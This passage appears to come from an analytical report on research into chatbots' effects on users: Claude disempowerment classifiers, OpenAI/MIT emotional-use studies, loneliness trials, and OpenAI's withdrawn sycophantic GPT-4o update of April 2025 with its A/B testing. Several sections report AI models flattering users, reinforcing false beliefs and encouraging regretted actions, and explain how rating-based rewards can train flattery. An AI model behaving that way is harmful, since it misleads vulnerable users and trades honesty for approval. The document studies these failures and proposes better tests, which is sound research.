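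Besides potential distortion, Sharma and colleagues found markers of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). They found no cases of actual value judgment distortion. To count as actual reality distortion, a conversation had to show clearly that the user had adopted or strengthened a false belief, or had acted on one. Saying "that makes sense" was not enough. Some users ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of such beliefs, and most of them expressed no regret. For actual action distortion, the user had to have acted because of Claude and then regretted it or recognised that the action did not reflect her own judgment. In typical cases, users had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative and later said "it wasn't me".

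Sharma and colleagues argue that these counts are probably a lower bound. A user who sends a message and loses a friend days later may never return to the conversation to report it, and others will not realise that anything went wrong.

This argument is convincing for actions. To be counted, a user had to act on Claude's guidance, come to see the action as a mistake or not their own, and make Claude's role clear in the same conversation. Very few people who regret sending a message would do all of that. Some counted cases will be false positives, because people can regret following good advice, such as when a well-judged invitation is refused. But the missing cases probably far outnumber the false positives.

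The count of conversations in which Claude distorted a user's beliefs could be too high or too low. Sharma and colleagues refined these classifiers on only a handful of real examples. Opus checked for actual distortion only in conversations it had already rated as having moderate or severe potential for it, and it flagged about one in ten of those. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole count, but an error rate of 5% would explain half of it. Opus also had to classify the belief as false and Claude as having contributed to it. A deeper problem is that many of these users arrived with the belief already formed, and even a better classifier could not show whether they would have become just as convinced by reading an online forum.

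### What user ratings reveal

Users who give a Claude response a thumbs up or thumbs down share the conversation with Anthropic, which keeps it longer than an ordinary one. Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on 563,612 of these conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, to find out what users thought of potentially disempowering conversations and whether such conversations were becoming more common.

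Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of all the conversations in this sample. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for each of the three kinds. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it did not arise just because people discussing their relationships give more generous ratings than people debugging code. But each rating covers the conversation up to that point, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. Also, only a self-selected minority of users give ratings.

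Ratings are poor evidence about manipulation because a successful deception leaves the user satisfied. A user who thinks Claude helped her see that her neighbours are spying on her has reason to click thumbs up. Conversations with signs of actual reality distortion received above-average approval. A developer that relied on ratings to detect this problem would conclude that its product was doing well. Training on those ratings could make the problem worse, as the later case of GPT-4o illustrates.

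Approval was below average in conversations where users appeared to have acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it. Anthropic describes this as a reversal of the usual pattern, but it partly follows from the definition. The classifier looked for users who expressed regret, resentment or a similar reaction, and such users are unlikely to give Claude a good rating. The result still suggests that some users change their minds once they see the consequences. It does not cover users who acted on Claude's advice and were glad they did, because the classifier did not count them.

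Approval was also low for actual value judgment distortion, but this result deserves less weight. Sharma and colleagues found no real examples while developing the classifier, so they had nothing to check its flags against.

### Why the rates rose in 2025

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Of the amplifying factors, vulnerability rose most, and moderate vulnerability reached about 4% of rated conversations by November. Signs of actual reality distortion peaked at about 1% in August, then fell somewhat. That peak is around twenty times the rate in the December sample of ordinary conversations, which shows how unrepresentative the rated ones are. They can still indicate a trend if the kind of person who leaves ratings did not change much.

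Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, shortly before the sharp increase, so the new models are an obvious possible cause. Sharma and colleagues doubt that the models fully explain the increase, because the rates rose over several months instead of jumping on release. Anthropic also reports that each generation of its models has been less sycophantic than the last. If that is right, a change in how people use Claude becomes a more plausible explanation, though a model can be less sycophantic on standard tests and still behave worse in long personal conversations.

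Personal subjects became more common among the rated conversations, but this cannot explain the whole increase in disempowerment potential, which also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Longer conversations could have contributed too, since the severity scale depends heavily on repetition.

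Sharma and colleagues also suggest that better models gave users fewer basic failures to complain about, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings. The published figures allow a rough check. Thumbs-down ratings fell from 24.3% of the total in October 2024 to 16.3% a year later. If users had stopped making some complaints and nothing else had changed, the share of every other type of conversation would have grown by only about a tenth. That seems too small to explain a sharp increase on its own.

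In an appendix analysis, months when a personal subject was more popular also tended to have more disempowerment potential within that subject, with a correlation of 0.92 for mental health. This adds little, because there were only about 14 months of data and any two quantities that both rose during 2025 would be correlated. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the result could appear even if users disliked disempowering responses.

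Anthropic could test the new models' contribution more directly by taking rated conversations from before May 2025, giving the user's messages to both the older and newer models, and comparing their next replies. Because both would receive the same messages, changes in who uses Claude and what they confide could not affect the comparison. But comparing single replies would miss any tendency of the newer models to draw people gradually into longer and more dependent conversations. To measure that, Anthropic would have to randomly assign real users to the older or newer models and follow them for months.

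## OpenAI and MIT's study of emotional use of ChatGPT

In spring 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of what they call affective use of ChatGPT, such as turning to it for comfort, affection or company. OpenAI examined its own users' records, and the MIT team led a randomised controlled trial with paid volunteers. The researchers applied the same classifiers to conversations from both studies, so the trial could test some possible explanations for patterns in the logs.

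### What OpenAI found in its records

The study of ordinary users focused on Advanced Voice Mode, then a new feature, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time. OpenAI suspected that speech would encourage more emotional use than text. In late 2024 it assembled a group of heavy users from everyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. It compared this group with a random sample of the feature's users.

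Five of OpenAI's 25 classifiers covered broad themes such as loneliness and dependence. The other 20 covered narrower signs, such as the user expressing affection, and ran only on conversations where a broad classifier had detected a related theme. Phang and colleagues report about 36 million classifications of over 3 million conversations, or about 12 per conversation. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an announcement written jointly with MIT, gives a figure of nearly 40 million "interactions", which probably means classifications rather than conversations.

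Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group did, and they triggered some, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often. But even among heavy users, emotional conversations were concentrated in a small group. OpenAI looked closely at about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English. Most of the classifiers were triggered rarely or never by the majority of these users, but in more than half of conversations by a few. The announcement concludes that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. That is a fair description of conversations, but ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so a pattern found in one user in 1,000 would involve over 400,000 people.

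OpenAI also followed the heavy users for up to three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, it fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, and a small group sloped upwards. This is weak evidence against the fear that chatbots steadily draw most heavy users into more emotional conversations, because people entered the group on an exceptionally busy day. If someone's busiest day came just after a break-up, their conversations would probably have become less emotional over the following weeks whatever the chatbot did. Phang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether ChatGPT or events in users' lives caused the upward slopes.

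In November 2024, 4,076 people, including 1,743 heavy users, answered a short survey, and OpenAI linked their answers to their accounts. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority did in either group. People who called it a friend also triggered the classifiers more often. This suggests that the classifiers detect something users would recognise, but the comparison covers only about 400 survey respondents who mostly used English.

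### The trial and its revised result

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), reports the trial separately. The team recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Each received a ChatGPT account, agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and earned $100 for finishing.

Participants were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more engaging voice. They were also randomly assigned to discuss personal topics (such as their most treasured memory), practical topics (such as budgeting), or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

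| Outcome | Scale | First measured |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Start of the study |
| Socialising with other people | 0 to 5 | Start of the study |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | End of the first week |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1 to 5 | End of the first week |

Because of the late first measurement, any dependence that formed in the opening days counts as part of the participant's starting point.

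Phang and colleagues reported mixed results. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. People assigned personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. The revised version of the trial paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions.

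The revised result is more reliable because the earlier differences came from analyses that controlled for time spent with the chatbot, which participants chose after researchers assigned them to a condition. Suppose even mildly lonely people chat with the engaging voice for an hour a day, while only very lonely people type for that long. Among participants who spent an hour a day, voice users would then be less lonely on average than text users, so voice would appear to relieve loneliness even if it had no effect.

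Chance findings were also likely. Comparing two voices with text, and two kinds of assigned topic with free choice, on each of four outcomes takes 16 tests. If those tests were independent and no condition had any effect, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 56%.

A null result from a trial of this size does not rule out small effects. With about 327 people using text and about as many using each voice, the trial had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. This rough calculation ignores the precision gained from the starting scores. The number of people who dropped out is also a concern, because randomisation makes groups comparable at the start but not necessarily at the end. The nine groups finished with similar numbers, the smallest having 99 people, so no condition lost far more people than the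 others, but different kinds of people could still have left each group.

Outcomes varied most clearly with the amount of use. Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required five minutes a day, but a few used it far more. The more time people spent using ChatGPT, the more their socialising declined over the month (correlation −0.217). For 981 people, that implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.28 to −0.16. The relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, but time spent with ChatGPT accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the change in socialising. The heaviest tenth of users also became significantly more dependent on the chatbot.

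This agrees with the platform data, where heavy users showed more signs of dependence. But neither study randomised how much people used ChatGPT. The trial set the same daily minimum for everyone, and the heavy users in both studies chose to use it more.

### The gap between heavy and light users

This is the selection problem described earlier, and it can be stated exactly. Let H be the people who use a chatbot heavily and L those who use it lightly. Let Y(1) be the dependence score a person would have after heavy use, and Y(0) the score the same person would have after light use. Writing E for an average, the gap that researchers observe is

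E[Y(1) | H] − E[Y(0) | L] = (E[Y(1) | H] − E[Y(0) | H]) + (E[Y(0) | H] − E[Y(0) | L]).

The left-hand side is the observed difference in average score between heavy and light users. On the right, the first bracketed expression is the effect of heavy use on heavy users. The second is the prior difference, meaning how far apart the groups would have been if everyone had used the chatbot lightly. Both depend on the counterfactual E[Y(0) | H], the average score heavy users would have had with light use. This term cancels when the two expressions are added, so we can estimate their sum from the data but not the size of each.

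Heavy users of a chatbot can score higher on dependence than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. For example, lonely people might score 2 on the dependence scale and everyone else 1, however much they use the chatbot. If 60% of heavy users are lonely, their average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. If 20% of light users are lonely, their average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. Heavy users then score 0.4 higher, entirely because of prior differences between the groups. Even a chatbot that lowered every heavy user's score by 0.2 would look harmful, because heavy users would still score 0.2 higher. Collecting three million conversations instead of three thousand would measure the gap more precisely, but it wouldn't separate the chatbot's effect from prior differences.

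Researchers can remove the gap in this example by comparing lonely heavy users with lonely light users, and doing the same for users who aren't lonely, but only if they know who is lonely. If their questionnaire puts one person in five in the wrong category, heavy users will still score about 0.36 higher among people classed as lonely and 0.21 higher among those classed as not lonely. OpenAI has much less information about most of its customers than a questionnaire would provide. Phang and colleagues note that at the time it did not even collect their gender.

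In the trial, people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09. This initial difference cannot fully explain why heavy users did worse, because the trial measured changes from each person's own starting point. People with unusually low scores also tend to drift back towards the average when they answer again, and participants who began with little social contact did tend to report more of it later. Since heavy users started slightly lower, this drift should have made them look slightly better by the end.

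Events during the month could still explain why heavy use accompanied declining contact with other people. A man who falls out with his closest friend in the second week, for example, may see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more. Long sessions could also quite plausibly displace some time with friends, since both take up the evening. The study's data cannot separate these explanations, and they may both be true. To separate them, the researchers would have had to randomise the amount of use, for example by capping it for some participants and encouraging it in others.

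### Testing whether voice makes people emotional

The pairing was most useful for studying voice. In an early sample of nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. From the logs alone, a reader could reasonably have concluded that a human-sounding voice makes people treat a chatbot as a companion.

In the trial, which randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, voice users showed no clear tendency towards more emotional conversations. ChatGPT's messages triggered the classifiers more often in text than with either voice. Phang and colleagues conclude that people looking for emotional contact choose voice themselves. If so, most of the gap between voice and text in the logs would reflect how the users already differed.

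This is probably right about most of the gap, but voice may still affect the people who like it. The trial estimated an average effect across volunteers, nearly 70% of whom had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and people who seek it out might respond quite differently. Participants in the voice groups could also switch to text, which would have made any effect of voice harder to detect.

The trial similarly tested the chatbot's personality, which bears more directly on manipulation. As OpenAI had instructed, the engaging voice produced more affectionate or personal messages than the neutral one, but users did not clearly do the same. If a warm manner quickly drew people into emotional exchanges, one would expect to see it here. Among the heaviest tenth of users, however, the most common combination was the engaging voice with no set topic. That could mean a warm voice keeps a few susceptible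 people talking, but the group had only about 98 people spread over nine combinations, so it could also be chance.

Phang and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether a model pushes someone into emotional use or goes along with what the person already wants. The same difficulty arose in the Claude study.

### What neither half covered

All nine combinations in the trial involved ChatGPT. On average, participants were less lonely and less sociable at the end than at the start, but without a group that used no chatbot, the trial cannot establish that ChatGPT caused either change. Loneliness might have fallen because of the season, or because people enjoyed taking part in something every day. Phang and colleagues list the missing group among the things they would change.

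The classifiers covered only English, and the web survey reached only people who chose to answer it. The trial's participants lived in the United States, and both studies excluded anyone who reported being under 18. The trial was also short, and assigning topics probably reduced emotional use, since people rarely confide in a chatbot on a researcher's instructions.

An experiment on ordinary users could have filled some of these gaps. OpenAI could have made its voice mode warmer for a random selection of users and followed the results for a year. Companies routinely run randomized tests on their live products for less sensitive purposes. Phang and colleagues rejected experiments of this kind unless users know about them and agree, particularly when the researchers are looking for psychological harm. This is a good reason not to run the experiment secretly, but it still allows for one with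 existing users who volunteer.

### Trials that include people without a chatbot

A much larger French trial has since made the missing comparison. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial ran in January and February 2026, according to its public registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*. The group asked to chat became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood compared with the control group. According to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), the trial had 12,365 participants, and those who chatted also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

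This is much stronger evidence of harm than the correlation in the MIT trial, because the people asked to use AI more were chosen at random. It is consistent with the fall in loneliness that the MIT participants reported. If loneliness tends to fall during a study anyway, a chatbot that slows the fall makes people lonelier than they would have been, and only a control group can show this.

The French result also has limits. In a trial this large, a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation would usually be statistically significant, so we can learn little from significance about how much lonelier people became. Participants knew what they had been asked to do, and being told to discuss personal matters with a machine every day might remind people that they have nobody else to tell. The trial also asked fairly ordinary adults to chat more, and the effects may be different for people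 who already chat for hours.

The result also depends on what people do instead. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better or worse than the journal. A company and a critic could therefore both describe the trial truthfully but give different impressions of the chatbot by choosing different comparisons.

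### Following people over time

Even without a trial, researchers can study whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first by surveying the same people over time. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People whose use of social chatbots increased later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later increased their use, but greater use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

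The broader measure probably deserves more weight, since answers to a single question vary with mood. But the two results suggest that chatbot use and users' feelings may affect each other. If so, a simple comparison of heavy and light users would attribute part of the gap to the wrong cause. Knowing the order of events doesn't establish the cause either. A woman who learns in March that her partner is leaving may start confiding in a chatbot in April and feel loneliest in June.

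Other researchers have linked surveys to users' conversations. Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon studied over 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service where people create and talk to fictional characters. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a summary of that research, reports that people who chatted more often and shared more personal information had lower well-being. These are correlations, so the decomposition above applies. The headline of PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) suggests a causal effect that the study design cannot support.

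*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) tries to get closer to cause and effect using public Reddit posts. The researchers first estimate how likely each person was to take up an AI companion, then match users with non-users who had a similar estimate (propensity score matching). They then compare how the two groups changed (difference-in-differences). If 10% of the users' posts mentioned loneliness beforehand and 14% did afterwards, while the share among similar non-users rose from 10% to 11%, the estimated effect would be (14 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 3 percentage points.

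The study found more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts among people who had started using AI companions, but also more emotional expression and more attention to relationships with others. Its method removes fixed differences between the groups. But it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the companion, which is doubtful if people tend to download one when their lives are getting worse. The users also wrote more about grief, which could mean that a companion helps people express it or that some users turned to one after someone died.

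### Outages and withdrawn models

Studying an outage could avoid some of these problems, because an outage cuts off all users at once, whatever is going on in their lives. Suppose ChatGPT fails for six hours on a Tuesday evening. A researcher could compare how heavy users felt that night with how they felt on other Tuesdays, then subtract the same difference for light users. Events such as break-ups would mostly cancel out, because outages rarely cause them. Economists call this a natural experiment. The timing of outages is not perfectly random, because systems fail more often when demand is high, and something that raises demand, such as a frightening news story, could also affect people's moods.

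First-hand accounts show what such a study might find. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. It adds that an outage did not necessarily distress everyone. In OpenAI's survey, heavy users reported slightly more distress than others at changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality. Neither finding comes from a natural experiment. People who panicked during an outage are more likely to write about it than people who were not upset, and the survey asked about feelings in general without measuring them when something changed.

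Even a well-designed outage study would mainly measure how people react to suddenly losing a chatbot. People also panic when they lose their phones, which shows how much they depend on them but not whether phones have made their lives worse. If a year of nightly conversations with a chatbot had led someone to lose her friends, a six-hour outage would be too short to reverse that, so the study would not detect it.

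When a developer permanently withdraws a model or changes its personality in an update, the change lasts long enough to reveal slower effects. But users can switch to a competitor, so a study would often compare one chatbot with another. The users who feel the loss most may also be the hardest to follow, because if they quit, the developer's logs would show only that their messages had stopped. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts, describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one chatbot over more than a year. After an update made it colder and more distant, this person felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and stopped using it.

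## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 that passed its A/B test

OpenAI usually tests changes to ChatGPT's personality on a small share of users before releasing them. In April 2025, users in one of these A/B tests responded well to an update to GPT-4o, then the default model. Unlike the log studies, the test assigned users to versions at random. OpenAI released the update but withdrew it within days because it flattered people too heavily, and later described it as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

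### Two accounts of the launch

OpenAI describes the update in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The New York Times gives another account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously. The article reports that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests on those, and the version that became the update, known internally as HH, stood out. Before launch, experienced staff also talked to the model at length, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check".

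| | OpenAI's posts | What employees told the New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return daily (four employees) |
| Testers' doubts | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy | Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off (one member) and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy (three employees) |

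The accounts differ most on how clear the warning was before the launch. OpenAI says the testers noticed something odd but were more concerned about tone and style. The employees say the team had already identified sycophancy and the company went ahead anyway. Both could be partly true, since a team can discuss a problem on Slack without entering it in a formal review. Staff also have some reason to remember their warnings as clear, while OpenAI was apologising in public and had some reason to describe them as vague. Neither side disputes that OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts because the users in the test had liked it.

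OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One had jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which it says took around 24 hours. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and paying users would follow.

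The flattery probably came mainly from training. OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

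A simplified example shows how that can happen. Let the reward for a response be

R = (1 − w) × P + w × U,

where P is its score on the main signal, U is its score from user ratings, and w is the weight on ratings. Suppose a candid answer about a bad business plan has P = 0.8 and U = 0.7, while a flattering one has P = 0.6 and U = 0.9. At w = 0.4, the candid answer earns 0.76 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours candour. At w = 0.6 they earn 0.74 and 0.78, and training favours flattery. Users' tastes are the same in both cases.

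The system message may have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's longer post does not list this among the causes or specify whether the A/B test used the same message. If the test did not use it, some of the behavior users complained about was never tested.

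### What the test measured

OpenAI assigned users to versions at random, so those who kept the old version showed what the others would have done without HH. If the four employees are right that people given HH came back more often, and the difference was too large to be chance, then HH caused it. Neither the Claude logs nor OpenAI's comparison of heavy and light users can support a causal claim that strong.

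An A/B test can only detect effects on outcomes that someone measures. The measures OpenAI lists are thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and usage patterns. Flattery can improve results on all three. Suppose a woman asks whether she should leave her job to open a bakery. The old version's response lists costs she has overlooked, and the new version's response praises her rare gift. She is more likely to give the praise a thumbs up, prefer it in a comparison, and return the next day to plan the menu. None of these measures would record whether she left her job.

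Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right. The Claude study also found that users gave above-average approval to conversations with disempowerment potential.

OpenAI also judged the update using the same kind of data it had trained it on. If people give flattering answers a thumbs up, training on thumbs ratings will teach the model to flatter, and the model will then score better in an A/B test that counts those ratings. The test was a fair check on whether training had achieved its aim, but it offered almost no protection against a wrong aim. The human testers were useful because their judgment did not depend on the ratings.

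Random assignment also doesn't control who gives a rating, because users decide whether to rate a response after seeing it. If HH's compliments led some satisfied users to leave a rating when they otherwise wouldn't have, approval would have risen even if nobody thought the answers were better.

The comparison group was a problem too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version released in late March. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. The test's comparison group probably used GG as well, since it was the default at the time. If so, even a perfect measure of sycophancy would only have shown how much worse HH was than a model that already flattered people.

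It is still unclear why users liked HH in the test but mocked it after release. The critics on social media were OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not represent the rest, and most people may have gone on liking HH until OpenAI withdrew it. People in an A/B test also see only their own conversations. Someone whom ChatGPT calls a genius may well believe it until thousands of other people post screenshots of the same compliment. OpenAI says it relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That is plausible, because people may tire of compliments they liked at first, but OpenAI's posts give no figures on how ratings changed during the test.

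### The size of test needed to detect a rare harm

OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose the company had measured such harm directly, and that a new version had doubled this share to 0.14%. With the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time, 350,000 more people would have shown these signs each week. Nobody has shown that HH or any other update had this effect.

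In a test with 10,000 users in each arm, OpenAI would expect 7 cases under the old version and 14 under the new one. A difference of that size could easily be chance. The standard deviation of a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so the difference between these two has a standard deviation of about √(7 + 14) ≈ 4.6. The expected gap of 7 is therefore about 1.5 standard deviations, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. A test of this size would have roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a real doubling.

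The chance that a test detects a real effect is called its power, and researchers often aim for 80%. The number of users needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the rates under the old and new versions. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power. For p₀ = 0.0007 and p₁ = 0.0014, n is about 33,600. The two arms together would include 67,200 people, or about one in 7,400 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

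Smaller effects need far larger tests. To detect a 10% relative increase, from 0.07% to 0.077%, OpenAI would need about 2.4 million users per arm. ChatGPT is one of the few products with enough users for such a test. If OpenAI released the update to everyone, the increase would affect 35,000 people a week.

These figures assume that OpenAI could identify every case without error. If a classifier wrongly flagged one user in 200, the false positives would outnumber the real cases in both arms, and detecting the doubling would take about 194,000 users per arm. False positives are less of a problem here than in the Claude study, because they cancel out of the comparison and only add noise if they are equally common in both arms. But a classifier that reads ChatGPT's replies as well as the user's messages could wrongly flag more users in the HH arm because of HH's gushing style.

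The main obstacle was probably the lack of a measure of distress, rather than the size of the test. Without such a measure, a test on all 500 million users would have missed the doubling. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and its investigators looked for things like fraud and foreign influence operations. OpenAI admits that its release process had no sycophancy test and did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. Yet it had published its study with MIT only weeks earlier, and could have run that study's classifiers on both arms of the HH test at little extra cost.

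### Designing a test for manipulation

A test for manipulation would need at least one measure that doesn't improve just because a deceived user is pleased. OpenAI could measure how often ChatGPT endorses a false claim, or how often users show signs of dependence. It could also ask people a month later whether they acted on ChatGPT's advice and how that turned out. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help with flattery that people tire of, but it would not detect a false belief that someone remains happy with.

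The test would also have to run for months. A company can do this by releasing an update to almost everyone while keeping a small random group, often called a holdback, on the old version. This would show whether dependence builds slowly and whether an early rise in enthusiasm fades. Analysts would have to keep including people who stopped using ChatGPT in the results, since those who leave may be the ones it has hurt or annoyed most.

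A holdback is also useful when a model changes often. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. If each of five updates raised the rate of some crisis sign by 15%, together they would double it, but each A/B test would compare a version only with the one before. With a starting rate of 0.07%, the first test would need more than a million users per arm to detect a 15% rise. Comparing the fifth update with a group still on the original version would need only about 33,600 per arm. If sycophancy had grown over several updates, as Altman's remark about the last couple of them suggests, this comparison would have been the most likely to reveal it.

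Heavy users need a separate analysis, because an average over everyone can hide a large effect on a few. If all the cases in the hypothetical example came from the heaviest 1% of users, the rate in that group would rise from 7% to 14%, and a test on heavy users alone would need only about 300 users per arm. Analysts would have to define heavy users by their use before the test, because a version that increased use would create new heavy users during the test, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. A test on existing heavy users would still miss people who became heavy users because of the new version.

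Finally, the company should decide in advance what result would end the test. This stopping rule has to account for repeated checks. If analysts check the data five times at regular intervals and stop whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. They can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, though for a harm as serious as psychosis it may be better to accept more false alarms. A separate rule should cover individuals, so that someone in an obvious crisis gets help without waiting for the test's results.

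A rule of this kind would also have made it harder for OpenAI to weigh its testers' unease against good test results after seeing those results, as it did in April 2025.

### Whether users must agree to it

OpenAI and MIT refused to run experiments of this kind on users who had not knowingly agreed. A defender of unannounced tests can reply that OpenAI changes ChatGPT for everyone several times a year without asking. Releasing HH to all users exposed far more people than the A/B test did, and it was much less informative because there was no comparison group. If a company may release a change to everyone without permission, it seems strange that it needs permission to try the change on a few people first and check whether it hurts them.

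This is convincing for updates that the company honestly expects to be improvements. Measuring users' distress during a test that would happen anyway makes them safer, and requiring individual consent would exclude many of the people researchers most need to include. Telling participants that a test concerns manipulation could also make them wary of flattery and so hide the effect. General notice, an easy way to opt out, and review by people outside the product team would probably be enough.

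The argument is much weaker if the company has good reason to believe that one version is harmful. Making ChatGPT more flattering for a random group to see how many become dependent would be wrong without their specific consent, because they would bear a risk with no benefit to themselves. A clause in the terms of service isn't specific consent. Children could not give that consent, and someone developing a delusion might not be able to either. For the same reason, a company can keep a holdback group on an old version only for a limited time once there is decent evidence that the new one is safer.

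Measuring distress also creates a privacy risk, since the company must label some users as possibly psychotic or dependent. It could reduce this risk by deleting the individual labels when the test ends and keeping only the totals for each arm.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before a launch. This addresses consent, but the volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts who are good at noticing odd behaviour rather than people who confide in ChatGPT. If OpenAI randomly assigned the volunteers to the old or new version, it would get a sound estimate of the effect on them, though that estimate might not apply to more vulnerable users.

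### What OpenAI has disclosed since

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, improve its A/B tests, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results looked good. Three months later, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company had changed how it uses feedback and does not measure success by time spent. It also said that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows the product is useful.

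By the employees' account, HH did well on how often users returned to ChatGPT. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A year later, Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* reports her claim that the company concealed features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" in order to maximise the time people spend on it. These are allegations, but internal A/B results on return visits could help to confirm or refute them.

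The most informative disclosure came in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy in early A/B tests, measured by scoring a random sample of responses. Compared with the latest GPT-4o, the share of sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. On a fixed set of messages chosen to provoke bad responses, the sycophancy score fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. The two methods roughly agree, which makes it more believable that GPT-5 flattered users less.

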